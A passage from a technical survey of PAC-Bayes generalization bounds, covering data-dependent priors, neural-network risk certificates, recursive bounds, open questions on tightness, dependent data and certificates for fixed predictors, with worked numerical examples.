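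Dziugaite and Roy used differential privacy, a condition on randomized algorithms under which replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. A prior chosen privately depends so little on each example that the theorem still holds with an added penalty. In their experiments the network weights came from a Gibbs distribution, with τ in place of β. For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes any probability under this distribution by a factor of at most e^(2τ/m), so a larger τ fits the data better but weakens the privacy guarantee. On MNIST, τ = 3,000 gave a test error of 12% and a certificate of 21%, while τ = 100,000 gave a test error of 6% and a certificate of 65%. The privacy guarantee holds for exact draws from the Gibbs distribution, but the noisy gradient descent that produced the weights only approximates them.

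### Why a learned prior can beat a perfect guess

If a bound is linear in the KL divergence, the data-free prior that is best on average is the posterior averaged over all possible samples, as Langford and Blum showed in 2003. A learner would need to know the data distribution to compute it. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* gives a case where a prior that depends on part of the data does better.

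In this case a linear classifier learns from 100 examples, each with a few informative features and 1,000 features of pure noise. The learner goes through the data once and gives the t-th example a weight of 1/t, much as SGD takes smaller steps later in training. The first 24 examples contribute 98% of the noise variance in the learned weights. The ideal data-free prior cannot include this noise, and its expected bound is above 1. A prior learned from those 24 examples already includes most of it, and the bound computed on the other 76 examples is about 0.15.

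The same paper tested the idea on real networks. The prior's centre came from an SGD run on a fraction of the data, with the same starting weights and the same order of early examples as the main run. Most of the variation between runs arises early in training, so the short run predicted the final weights fairly well. For Gaussian noise around the weights that SGD finds, the best certificate on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% in earlier work. The certificate became looser as the main run reached lower training errors, which suggests that late training adds movement the prior cannot predict.

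Minimizing the bound over the posterior as well gave a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of about 20% and a certified error bound of about 23%. An ordinary network of the same design had an error of about 16%. The randomized networks kept improving as more of the data went to learning the prior, up to about 90%.

### Certificates close to the test error

Early attempts to certify classifiers on CIFAR-10 were discouraging. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) mentions certificates three times as large as the test error. Its follow-up, *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020), obtained much tighter certificates with learned priors.

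"Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks" built its prior by training an ordinary network on 50% or 70% of the data and adding Gaussian noise around the learned weights. The prior overfitted easily, so this training used dropout, which randomly switches off units. The posterior started at the prior and was trained on all the data by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound. The certificate was then computed from the examples not used to train the prior, with 150,000 sampled networks and a total failure probability of 3.5%.

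The table shows the paper's results for one training objective, the quadratic form (√(R+A/2) + √(A/2))². The last column, added for this report, gives the Chernoff test-set bound that the ordinary network at the prior's centre would get from the same certifying examples if its error on them equalled its test error.

| Network | Examples for the prior | Test error, prior's centre | Test error, randomized network | Certificate | Test-set bound, prior's centre |
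|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0 | 87.9% | 9.2% | 31.6% | |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0 | 94.8% | 5.1% | 21.7% | |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 25,000 | 25.2% | 24.5% | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 25,000 | 16.9% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 35,000 | 14.9% | 14.6% | 18.1% | 15.7% |

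On MNIST, learning the prior reduced the certificates by a factor of more than ten. The 15-layer network, with about 13 million weights, has a certificate of 18.1%, within four percentage points of its test error.

### The objection that this is only a test set

In the table, the randomized network is hardly more accurate than the prior's centre, and the plain test-set bound is lower than the PAC-Bayes bound in every row where the prior was learned. When the KL divergence is zero, the PAC-Bayes bound is a test-set bound with an extra correction. The correction is there because the PAC-Bayes bound lets the learner choose the posterior freely, and a learner who stays at the prior does not use that freedom.

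*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) develops this objection furthest. Its method can adapt the size of the KL term to the problem, and with a learned prior the term shrank almost to zero, especially when the prior was trained on most of the data. Learned priors lowered its certificates for compressed networks from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. But the bound constrains only the step from prior to posterior, so it does not explain why the prior, where nearly all of the learning happened, works on new data. García-Pérez and colleagues likewise regard learned priors on CIFAR-10 as a train-test split with added complexity.

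The objection seems right as far as explanation goes. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* concedes that a learner who only wants the tightest bound should train on most of the spare data and keep a small fraction as a test set. It defends data-dependent priors as a way to study SGD, because they measure how much of the final weights the early examples determine, which a held-out error rate does not.

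Defenders of learned priors point out that the whole sample still shapes the posterior, whereas a test set contributes nothing to the classifier. The benefit depends on the task. For the 9-layer CIFAR-10 network, another training objective, based on the PAC-Bayes-λ bound, lowered the test error from 25.2% at the prior's centre to 23.1%. But the guarantee lost most of its tightness, with a certificate of 37.3%.

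The bound also serves as a training objective and a criterion for choosing settings. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* varied six settings over more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST and found that certificates and test errors rose and fell together, so it used the certificate instead of a validation set for all later choices. Accounting for such a search with a union bound loosens the certificate very little. Even 42 million combinations would add only 17.6 nats, or 0.0006 per example with 30,000 certifying examples. A union bound over candidates works just as well on a held-out set, so this advantage is not exclusive to PAC-Bayes.

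PAC-Bayes certificates compare best with test-set bounds when samples are small. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on four data sets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples, after deleting up to 98% of the data. With at least 75% deleted, the PAC-Bayes certificates were clearly tighter than both the Chernoff and the binomial test-set bounds. In the most extreme cases, the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% with 92 examples left and below 50% with 75 left, while the test-set bounds were between 70% and 80%.

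Part of this gap comes from how the experiment divided the data. The test set was 10% of the 75 examples, or about eight, and even with no errors on eight examples the binomial bound would be 34%. The PAC-Bayes method kept between 20% and 50% of its data for the certificate and used the split that gave the lowest certificate. Choosing a split this way also requires a union bound, which matters when the certificate is computed from so few examples. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results with a 20% test set. Their conclusion conflicts with that of Foong and colleagues, who found PAC-Bayes bounds at best comparable to test-set bounds on small samples.

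### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Another defect of a plain split is that the certificate's denominator includes only the certifying examples, so it is the same whether the prior was trained on 50 examples or 50,000. If data arrive in batches and each posterior becomes the next prior, the denominator includes only the last batch. Seldin calls this a leaky pipeline.

Wu and colleagues fixed the leak by splitting the true error instead of only the data. Write L(Q) for the true error of Q, and pick a number γ between 0 and 1 without looking at the certifying part. Then

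L(Q) = [L(Q) - γL(P)] + γL(P).

P is the prior for Q, but it is also a posterior relative to an earlier, data-free prior P_0. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound on L(P) therefore has the penalty KL(P||P_0) and can use all m examples, including those used to train P. Only the bracketed term, called the excess loss, has to be bounded using the second part of the data alone.

The excess loss takes fewer examples to estimate if P and Q mostly err on the same examples, because its variance is then small. For each certifying example, the method draws one classifier from P and compares it with one from Q. The result is 1 if only Q's classifier errs, 1-γ if both err, 0 if neither does and -γ if only P's errs. The ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl bound would treat this value as binary and lose the benefit of the small variance. Wu and colleagues instead write it as a sum of three binary variables and apply kl inversion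 to each.

The same step can be repeated. With T parts, the distribution at stage t trains on parts 1 to t, and parts t to T evaluate it. If E_t is the limit on the excess loss at stage t, the certificates follow the recursion

B_t = E_t + γB_(t-1).

A union bound over the stages adds ln T to each numerator.

In the MNIST experiment with eight stages and γ = 1/2, the parts of the data grew from 469 examples to 30,000. The first stage had a certificate of 61.2%. The second had an excess-loss limit of 11.4%, and adding half of 61.2% gave a certificate of 42%. The last had a limit of 7.4%, and adding half of the previous certificate of 16.6% gave 15.8%. The first certificate had been halved seven times and contributed only about half a percentage point to this total.

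Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, relates these updates to two common training tricks: "cold" posteriors, which weight the data more heavily than Bayes' rule does, and KL annealing, which gradually raises the weight of the KL term. In the MNIST run, the second stage trains on the 469 new examples but divides its KL divergence by the 59,532 examples that will be used to evaluate it, so the penalty is about 127 times weaker than usual. At the last stage both numbers are 30,000, so the penalty has its usual weight.

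The table gives results on ten-class MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, each with 60,000 training examples. The third method uses half of the data to train both a prior and a single reference classifier, then bounds the posterior's excess loss over that classifier.

| Method | MNIST: test error | MNIST: certificate | Fashion-MNIST: test error | Fashion-MNIST: certificate |
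|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half of the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Same, with excess loss | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

Deeper recursion improved both the error and the certificate. With only two stages, the recursive certificate was worse than the excess-loss method's, so the gain depends on having several stages.

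However, the baselines in this comparison are weak. A prior trained on half of MNIST gave a certificate of 40.8% here, but 2.8% or less in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*. The recursive method's 15.8% is also far above that figure. The experiment therefore shows that recursion helps within one training set-up, but not whether it would improve the best certificates. Tasdighi and colleagues also computed recursive certificates for simulated robots, which are further evidence that recursion helps.

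## 2002 to 2026: how tight the theorem can be made

A good prior shrinks the KL divergence but does not change the term ln ξ(m)/m. When the posterior equals the prior, this term is the only difference between the PAC-Bayes-kl bound and the Chernoff test-set bound. In his 2002 doctoral thesis, Langford asked whether the bound could be proved without it. The table shows how much the term matters in the running example, for three posteriors that all have a training error of 5%.

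| Posterior | KL(Q\|\|P) | With the term | Without it | Proof of the smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the prior | 0 | 7.9% | 6.9% | Test-set bound |
| Uniform over 10,000 candidates | 4.6 | 8.96% | 8.15% | None |
| A single candidate | 13.8 | 10.7% | 10.0% | Occam's Razor bound |

The uncorrected formula is valid at both extremes. If Q = P, the learner fixed the posterior in advance, so the posterior's average loss on each example is a number between 0 and 1 and the Chernoff bound applies. If Q is a single classifier, the union bound covers it. Langford's question is whether one guarantee can cover all posteriors at once, including those between these extremes.

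### The limit of the standard proof

In the theorem for an arbitrary comparison function Δ, the certificate is the largest p that satisfies

Δ(q, p) ≤ A + ln I(m)/m, with A = (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/m,

where q is the training error of Q. Foong and colleagues proved that no convex Δ can bring this certificate below the uncorrected value. A shortened version of their argument goes as follows.

A convex function lies on or above its tangent planes. Take the plane that touches Δ at the point (q, p), and write its height there as aq + bp - c. Replacing Δ by this plane can only lower I(m). For a linear function, the derivation of the Chernoff bound already gives the mean of the exponential, so for a classifier with true error p

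ln I(m)/m ≥ bp - c + ln(1 - p + p e^a).

Subtracting this from Δ(q, p) = aq + bp - c leaves

Δ(q, p) - ln I(m)/m ≤ aq - ln(1 - p + p e^a).

The right side is Catoni's function G_β with β = -a, which never exceeds kl(q||p). So every p with kl(q||p) ≤ A also satisfies the inequality for Δ, and the theorem cannot exclude it. In the running example, no comparison function gives a bound below 8.15%, the best Catoni bound.

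A valid certificate needs a Δ chosen before the sample is drawn. On every sample, the certificate is at least as large as the value of the uncorrected formula. The average uncorrected value is therefore a lower bound on the expected certificate, whatever the data distribution, prior and learning algorithm. The two are equal on some problems, for instance when the training error and the KL divergence are the same on every sample, because the learner can then know the best β in advance.

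Foong and colleagues left open whether some Δ always reaches the floor. They searched for a good Δ numerically, representing it as a small neural network constrained to be convex, with 30 examples and δ = 0.1. In one test, the training error and KL divergence were equally likely to be 30% and 1 or 40% and 50. The learned Δ gave an average certificate close to the floor and lower than that of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which beat every Catoni bound with a fixed β.

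If some Δ reached the floor for every data distribution, the answer to Langford's question would be yes. The certificate from Δ is never below the uncorrected value, so if their averages were equal, the two would agree on practically every sample, and the uncorrected value would have the same guarantee. If no such Δ existed, that would rule out only proofs of this type, and Langford's question would stay open.

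### Tasks with 30 to 60 examples

The correction matters most on small samples, where a test set also takes data that training needs. Foong and colleagues tested how tight each bound can be when everything is tuned to tighten it. Each task was a two-class problem on a line, with labels given by the sign of a random smooth function. For each bound, they trained separate neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to turn a small data set into a prior and a posterior that made the bound as low as possible on average. They then compared the bounds on 1,024 new tasks, with δ = 0.1. The prior, or the classifier in the test-set case, could use between 0% and 80% of each data set.

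The PAC-Bayes-kl bound was the loosest. Catoni's bound, the learned comparison function and the uncorrected formula gave almost identical values, so a better choice of Δ could hardly have tightened the bound on these tasks. With 40% of the data used for the prior, Catoni's bound was slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. But the binomial-tail test-set bound, with 40% of the data used for training, was the tightest.

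The floor explains part of this result. When Q = P, the floor equals the Chernoff test-set bound, which is looser than the binomial tail bound. With 18 of 30 examples held out and one test error, the binomial tail bounds the error rate at about 20%, and the Chernoff form at about 24%. No choice of Δ can remove this difference. Foong and colleagues' second open problem is whether some other PAC-Bayes bound reduces to the binomial tail when Q = P.

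The test-set bound gave the tightest certificate, but at the 40% split its classifiers had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes ones, which had learned from all the data. The tasks were also one-dimensional, with normal priors and posteriors, and a user with a single data set doesn't have 80,000 related tasks on which to tune the bound.

### An approach through data processing

Guan and colleagues address the gap between the PAC-Bayes-kl bound and the Occam's Razor bound with a different proof, based on the data-processing inequality. Under this inequality, applying the same operation to two random quantities cannot increase the divergence between their distributions.

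Consider two ways to produce a pair of a sample and a classifier. In the first, the classifier comes from the prior, independently of the sample. In the second, the learner picks it after seeing the sample. Call a pair bad if kl(training error||true error) is at least ln(1/δ₀)/m. With an independent classifier, the test-set bound limits the probability of a bad pair to δ₀. Now reduce each pair to a yes-or-no answer, bad or not. Guan and colleagues measure the distance between the two ways with the Rényi divergence D_α, a relative of the KL divergence that gives more weight to large probability ratios as its order α > 1 grows. The data-processing inequality then yields

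probability of a bad pair with the learner's choice ≤ (δ₀ e^(D_α))^((α-1)/α).

The worst learner always picks the classifier with the largest kl. Even then, e^(D_α) is at most 1/P_min, where P_min is the smallest prior probability of any classifier. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for δ₀ gives their theorem: with probability at least 1-δ, for every classifier c,

kl(training error of c||true error of c) ≤ (ln(1/P_min) + (α/(α-1)) ln(1/δ))/m.

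The binomial sum does not appear. With a uniform prior, the bound approaches the Occam's Razor bound as α goes to infinity, which is 10.0% in the running example. At α = 2 it is 10.5%, below the 10.7% of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound for a single classifier.

However, the theorem needs a finite class, since a continuous prior has no positive minimum, and it bounds every classifier using the smallest prior probability in the class. For a classifier with half the prior probability, the Occam's Razor bound gives 7.1%, while this theorem gives 10.1%. The theorem also ignores how widely a posterior spreads. For the randomized classifier over 10,000 candidates, it gives 10.0%, against 8.96% from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. It therefore closes the gap only where the union bound had already closed it, and leaves Langford's question unanswered for spread-out posteriors.

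*Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) instead changes the KL term, proving that a different divergence can strictly improve on it. For large samples, the new bound replaces the KL divergence, up to constants, with the product of the KL divergence and the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set. Suppose Q matches P except that it moves a tenth of its probability to a region where P has probability e^(-1000). The KL divergence is about 100, but the total variation distance is 0.1, so the product is only 10. In the running example the distance is 0.99, so the product is almost no improvement. The new bound also keeps a logarithm of √m, like the one Maurer found unavoidable in the standard proof.

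The penalty for selecting from many unrelated classifiers, however, cannot be removed. *Tight Bounds on the Binomial CDF, and the Minimum of i.i.d Binomials* (2025) considers r classifiers that have the same true error p and err independently. With high probability, the lowest training error q among them satisfies kl(q||p) ≥ ln r/m minus a term of order ln m/m. This lower limit matches the union bound when r is very large. For a million classifiers and 1,000 examples, the subtracted term exceeds ln r/m, so the limit is trivial.

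None of these results proves or refutes the uncorrected bound for arbitrary posteriors.

### An easy problem that defeats every prior

A threshold classifier on the points 1 to n labels every point above some position k "yes" and the rest "no". Learning one is among the simplest learning problems. If some threshold makes no errors, the learner can pick any threshold that fits the examples. With 1,000 examples, the chosen threshold's true error is at most 0.37% with probability 95%, for any n.

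A PAC-Bayes certificate for the same problem does depend on the length of the line. Any prior over the n thresholds gives at least one position k a probability of 1/n or less. Suppose the data consist of two points, k with label "no" and k+1 with label "yes", each appearing half of the time. Every other threshold errs half of the time, so a good posterior must put nearly all its probability on k, and its KL divergence from the prior is at least about ln n. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, the certificate exceeds 50% once n passes about 10^298.

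A prior chosen with knowledge of the data distribution would avoid this problem by concentrating on k, but Livni and Moran (2020) proved that such knowledge does not help in general. For any learning algorithm, sample size and number N, a long enough line has an error-free threshold problem on which, with at least a fixed probability, the learner either errs often or has a KL divergence above N. This holds for every prior, including one tailored to the problem.

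That can happen, for example, when a learner spreads its probability evenly over the positions between the largest "no" example and the smallest "yes" example, and the data points sit at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Most positions in any gap then lie just below its upper end, so the posterior concentrates next to the smallest "yes" example. That example changes from sample to sample, and no single prior can be close to all the resulting posteriors. The typical divergence grows with the number of points. A learner that spread its probability by another rule would fail under a different spacing. Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that every sufficiently large structure must contain, to show that a bad arrangement always exists.

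*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) concludes from their theorem that a class must have finite Littlestone dimension if it has a learner whose KL divergence stays under control for every data distribution, with a prior that may depend on the distribution. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force when the learner predicts one example at a time. Thresholds on an unlimited line have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1.

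The obstacle is specific to this form of the bound. Alquier reports that conditional PAC-Bayes bounds later overcame it. These bounds let the prior depend on a pool of 2m examples, of which the training sample is a random half. Thresholds can label 2,000 points in only 2,001 different ways, so a uniform prior over those labellings keeps the KL divergence to at most ln 2,001 ≈ 7.6 for any line.

### Blocks of the sample, and bounds on average

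Deterministic learning rules with real-valued outputs cause a similar failure. Suppose the examples come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1, and the learner outputs their average. The loss is the squared distance from a new example, capped at 1. The posterior puts all its probability on the average, which has a continuous distribution, so its KL divergence from any prior is infinite with probability 1.

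Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, avoid this by measuring how much each part of the sample reveals about the output. "MAC" stands for "mean approximately correct": the bound holds for the average over samples, not with high probability. Cut the m examples into blocks of b. Let Q_j be the distribution of the learner's output when only block j is known and the other examples remain random. For losses between 0 and 1, Frey and colleagues prove

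kl(mean training loss||mean true loss) ≤ (1/m) × the sum over blocks of the mean of KL(Q_j||P).

With a single block, this is the ordinary bound in expectation. With smaller blocks, the examples outside each block add randomness to the output. In the averaging problem, Q_j is a normal distribution with variance (m-b)/m². If the prior has the same variance and is centred on μ, the mean divergence per block is b/(2(m-b)), and the right side of the bound is 1/(2(m-b)). For m = 1,000 and b = 1, that is 0.0005, so by Pinsker's inequality the mean true loss exceeds the mean training loss by at most 0.016. With blocks of 500, the limit is 0.022. The bound fails only at b = 1,000, where Q_j has zero variance.

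This prior is centred on the unknown μ, and Q_j also depends on the data distribution. A learner therefore can't compute a certificate from the result, but the result helps to analyse an algorithm whose data are partly understood.

Frey and colleagues also asked whether a version of the block bound could hold with high probability, as in PAC-Bayes. They constructed a learning problem in which the learner overfits badly on a few rare samples and otherwise outputs a rule with zero loss. The rare samples barely affect the average, so the block bound shrinks like 1/√m, but a high-probability bound has to allow for them. If a bound has the form A_m + B_m ln(1/δ), with A_m shrinking to zero and B_m shrinking faster than 1/ln m, it is false for some δ once m is large enough. Ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds for the same loss gap can have a B_m of order 1/√m, which shrinks much faster. Even on the rare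 samples, the block divergences add up to only about ln m, so using their actual values instead of their averages would not make the bound large enough to cover the overfitting.

Markov's inequality converts the average into a high-probability bound when the comparison function is never negative, but it multiplies the right side by 1/δ. At δ = 0.001 that is a factor of 1,000, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound would add ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the numerator.

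### Losses with more than two values

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is also loose for losses with more than two values, because it treats them as if they had only two. A typical case is the difference between two classifiers' losses, which is 1 if only the first is wrong, -1 if only the second is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that on 1,000 examples the difference is 1 thirty times, -1 twenty times and 0 the other 950 times, for an average of 0.01. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 gives an average of 0.505, and the kl bound treats the rescaled values like flips of a nearly fair coin. For two classifiers fixed in advance and δ = 0.05, the bound limits the true difference to at most 8.7 percentage points.

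Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, split the loss Z at a chosen point μ:

Z = μ + max(0, Z-μ) - max(0, μ-Z).

With μ = 0, both parts are binary, and the first counts the thirty examples while the second counts the twenty. Inverting the kl upwards for the first part and downwards for the second, each with failure probability δ/2, gives an upper bound of 4.7% and a lower bound of 1.0%, so the true difference is at most 3.7 points. The PAC-Bayes version adds the KL divergence and the binomial correction to the limit on the kl in each inversion.

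The split is tight for three values, but not necessarily for more. The decomposition into binary steps that Wu and colleagues used for their recursive certificates extends the idea to any loss with finitely many values. If an essay-marking program can incur losses of 0, 0.3 or 1, then

Z = 0.3 × (1 if Z ≥ 0.3, else 0) + 0.7 × (1 if Z = 1, else 0),

and the kl inequality applies to each step. Seldin also includes a version for continuous losses.

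Bernstein-type bounds use the variance directly. In the form by Maurer and Pontil (2009), for a loss between 0 and 1 with sample variance V,

true loss ≤ average loss + √(2V ln(2/δ)/m) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(m-1)).

When V is small, the remaining penalty falls like 1/m instead of 1/√m. For the two classifiers above, whose loss difference has a range of 2, the limit is 4.6 points, between the other two limits. Tolstikhin and Seldin proved the first PAC-Bayes version in 2013.

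*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) derives both kinds of bound from one inequality, which comes from a game where a gambler bets on whether each new loss will fall above or below a claimed mean. If the claim is true, the gambler's expected wealth does not grow, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ times the starting stake with probability at most δ. Large wealth is therefore evidence against the claimed mean. One simplification of the inequality gives Maurer's bound up to a constant inside the logarithm, and another gives an empirical Bernstein bound. The unsimplified inequality is tighter than the Bernstein bound derived from it but has no equally simple formula.

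### Examples that depend on each other

The proofs use independence to replace the mean of a product with a product of means. Successive measurements from a machine, or successive states of a simulated robot, are not independent. Earlier extensions to such data, including PAC-Bayes bounds for time series, instead make an assumption about how quickly the dependence fades. The resulting bounds contain quantities that describe this fading, such as "mixing coefficients", which the learner usually does not know.

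Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, assume instead that the process restarts from time to time. A queue, one of their examples, restarts each time it empties, because its future then no longer depends on its past. The stretches between restarts, called cycles, are independent, but observations within a cycle may depend on each other in any way. The learner must be able to see when a restart happens.

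The proof compares the total loss in a cycle with the cycle's length times the long-run true loss. Their difference has mean zero, and it is independent from cycle to cycle. If no cycle is longer than u, the result has a form that a learner can compute. Fix λ between 0 and m/u before seeing the data. Let D be the number of observations in complete cycles and ℓ_j the length of cycle j. With probability at least 1-δ, every posterior Q satisfies

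true loss of Q ≤ training loss of Q + (m/(λD)) × (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + Σ_j g(λℓ_j/m) - ln(1-λu/m)),

where g(x) = -ln(1-x) - x, or about x²/2 for small x, and the training loss counts only complete cycles.

Suppose the running example's 1,000 observations came in 100 independent cycles of ten. Even at the best λ, the bound gives a limit of about 50%, which is useless. If the cycles have a known fixed length, it is simpler to treat each one as a single example with a graded loss. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound with m = 100 then gives 20.8%. Banerjee and Alquier's contribution is a bound that handles cycles of random length, though its constants could be improved. With cycles of length 1, where the data are independent, it gives 18%, compared with 8.96% from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

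If cycles can be arbitrarily long, the bound gains two more terms. One is the observed share of cycles longer than u. The other depends on the average length that such cycles contribute in the long run, which the learner cannot compute from the data. Without this second term, the learner can compute the formula, but it is no longer guaranteed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ on a finite sample. The term is the same for every classifier, so the learner can still minimize the bound over posteriors without knowing it. Its contribution shrinks like ln m/m when long cycles are exponentially rare, faster than the main penalty's 1/√m, but it can be as large as the rest of the penalty when long cycles are common enough to make the variance of the cycle length infinite.

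In their analysis, the effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the mean cycle length. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this dependence in general. In the queue example, each customer needs two time slots of service. If a new customer arrives with probability 0.4 in each slot, the mean cycle lasts three slots, so 1,000 observations are equivalent to about 333 independent ones.

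## 2018 to 2026: certificates for a single fixed predictor, up to language models

The PAC-Bayes theorem certifies a classifier that randomly draws a new rule for each prediction, but almost everyone deploys a fixed one. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient who asks twice should not get different answers. A certificate can carry over to a fixed predictor in four ways, each with its own drawback.

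### Majority votes

The majority vote predicts the label to which the posterior Q gives the most weight. Its true error is at most twice that of the randomized classifier. Let W be the share of Q's probability on classifiers that get a random example wrong. If the vote is wrong, the correct label has at most half of the weight, so W is at least 1/2. The mean of W is the true error of the randomized classifier, so by Markov's inequality, W is at least 1/2 with probability at most twice that error.

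In the running example, the certificate of 8.96% for the randomized classifier becomes 17.9% for the vote of the 10,000 candidates. The learner would get a better certificate by picking any one candidate, since the Occam's Razor bound gives each of them 10.0%.

The factor of 2 also applies to the linear classifiers from the chapter on support vector machines. When the posterior is a Gaussian centred on w, the draws' scores on each input are spread symmetrically around the score of w. More than half of the draws therefore agree with w, so the majority vote is w itself. For the 1,000 examples with margin 0.3, the certificate of 5.9% becomes about 12% for the fixed classifier. A neural network at the centre of a Gaussian lacks this symmetry and may disagree with the majority vote.

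The factor can be nearly exact. If just over half of the voters err together on 20% of inputs and none err elsewhere, the average voter errs about 10% of the time and the vote 20%. If instead the voters err on different inputs, the vote can be almost perfect, but the factor-two bound is the same. Better bounds therefore use the joint error, the probability that two classifiers drawn from Q both err on the same example. This is the mean of W², and Markov's inequality applied to W² gives

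true error of the vote ≤ 4 × joint error.

The C-bound also uses the disagreement d, the probability that two draws from Q give different labels. If the randomized classifier's true error r is below 1/2, then

true error of the vote ≤ 1 - (1-2r)²/(1-2d).

If 100 equally weighted voters each err independently on 10% of inputs, the factor-two bound on the majority vote's error is 20%, the joint-error bound is 4.4% and the C-bound is 0.6%. The actual error is practically zero.

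The learner also has to estimate the joint error from data. The PAC-Bayes theorem applies to pairs of classifiers, but the KL divergence doubles. If the 10,000 candidates each made their 50 training errors on unrelated examples, two draws would both err on about 0.25% of the training examples. The certificate for the joint error would be 2.4%, and the vote's certificate would be 9.5% instead of 17.9%.

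Alquier points out that, for a convex loss such as squared error, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the randomized predictor's expected loss, by Jensen's inequality.

### A single draw from the posterior

Another option is to draw one classifier from Q and keep it. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) traces such bounds to Catoni. In the version by Rivasplata and colleagues, with probability at least 1-δ over both the sample and the draw of c,

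kl(training error of c||true error of c) ≤ (ln(Q(c)/P(c)) + ln(ξ(m)/δ))/m.

The proof is shorter than that of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound because it needs no change of measure and no Jensen step. As noted earlier, Y(c) = exp(m × kl(training error of c||true error of c)) has a mean of at most ξ(m) for every classifier. When Y(c) is weighted by P(c)/Q(c) and averaged over draws from Q, the factors of Q(c) cancel. The result is at most the average of Y(c) under the prior, whose mean over samples is at most ξ(m). Markov's inequality then gives the bound.

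In the running example, Q(c)/P(c) is 100 for each of the 10,000 candidates, so the drawn classifier gets the same 8.96% certificate as the randomized classifier. The 5% failure probability now also includes the chance of an unlucky draw. The learner must keep the first draw, because choosing a favourite among the 10,000 would make the posterior a point mass, raising the ratio to a million and the certificate to 10.7%.

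The penalty also varies from draw to draw. For a Gaussian posterior at distance μ from a prior of the same width, it is μ²/2 + μz, where z is a standard normal number. At μ = 9 its average is the KL divergence, 40.5, and its standard deviation is 9. This makes the bound harder to minimize during training, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* notes. Viallard and colleagues (2024) removed the dependence on the draw by using the Rényi divergence of order λ > 1. Their theorem implies, with probability at least 1-δ,

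kl(training error of c||true error of c) ≤ (D_λ(Q||P) + ln ξ(m) + ((2λ-1)/(λ-1)) ln(2/δ))/m.

With λ = 2, the running example gives 10.5%. For the Gaussians above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is also twice the KL divergence.

Bastian and colleagues apply both theorems to majority votes. Zantedeschi and colleagues had earlier put a distribution over the voters' weights and drawn a new set of weights for each prediction. Bastian and colleagues draw the weights once and certify the resulting vote, which avoids the factor of 2. They report competitive accuracy and certificates, with less training time than the randomized votes.

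### The posterior mean

With a Gaussian posterior over a network's weights, the natural fixed predictor is the network at its centre. For losses that vary smoothly, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, show exactly what moving to the centre costs. Call the loss at the centre minus the average loss under Q the Jensen gap. It has a true value and a value on the training data, and adding and subtracting them gives

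true loss at the centre ≤ training loss at the centre + PAC-Bayes penalty + (true gap - training gap).

The remaining work is to bound the last bracket for all centres at once. For a linear predictor with one output, inputs of length at most 1, weight vectors of length at most R, posterior noise of standard deviation σ and a loss between 0 and 1, they obtain

true loss of w ≤ training loss of w + 2√2 βRσ/√m + 4βσ²√(2 ln(8/δ)/m) + √((|w|²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ))/(2(m-1))).

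Here β limits the curvature of the loss. For the earlier 1,000 examples with margin 0.3, scaled to length 1, and with the softened error count F̄(y w·x) as the loss, β is 0.242. With |w| = R = 6 and σ = 0.6, the training loss is 3.6% and the three penalties are 7.8, 3.5 and 17.4 percentage points, so the bound on the true loss is 32%. A misclassified example has a softened loss of at least 1/2, so the true error is at most 65%. The version with kl inversion bounds the loss by 27% and the error by 53%. The earlier bound using the factor of 2 was much tighter on this problem.

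The method's advantage is that it covers regression and smooth neural networks, and its bound can use the training loss. Older bounds for fixed networks count the examples whose margin is below some threshold, and that count has no useful gradient. Every added term also shrinks to zero as m grows, whereas one earlier margin-based method leaves a term that does not. For neural networks, the penalty depends on the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, which measure flatness.

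### Code lengths as priors

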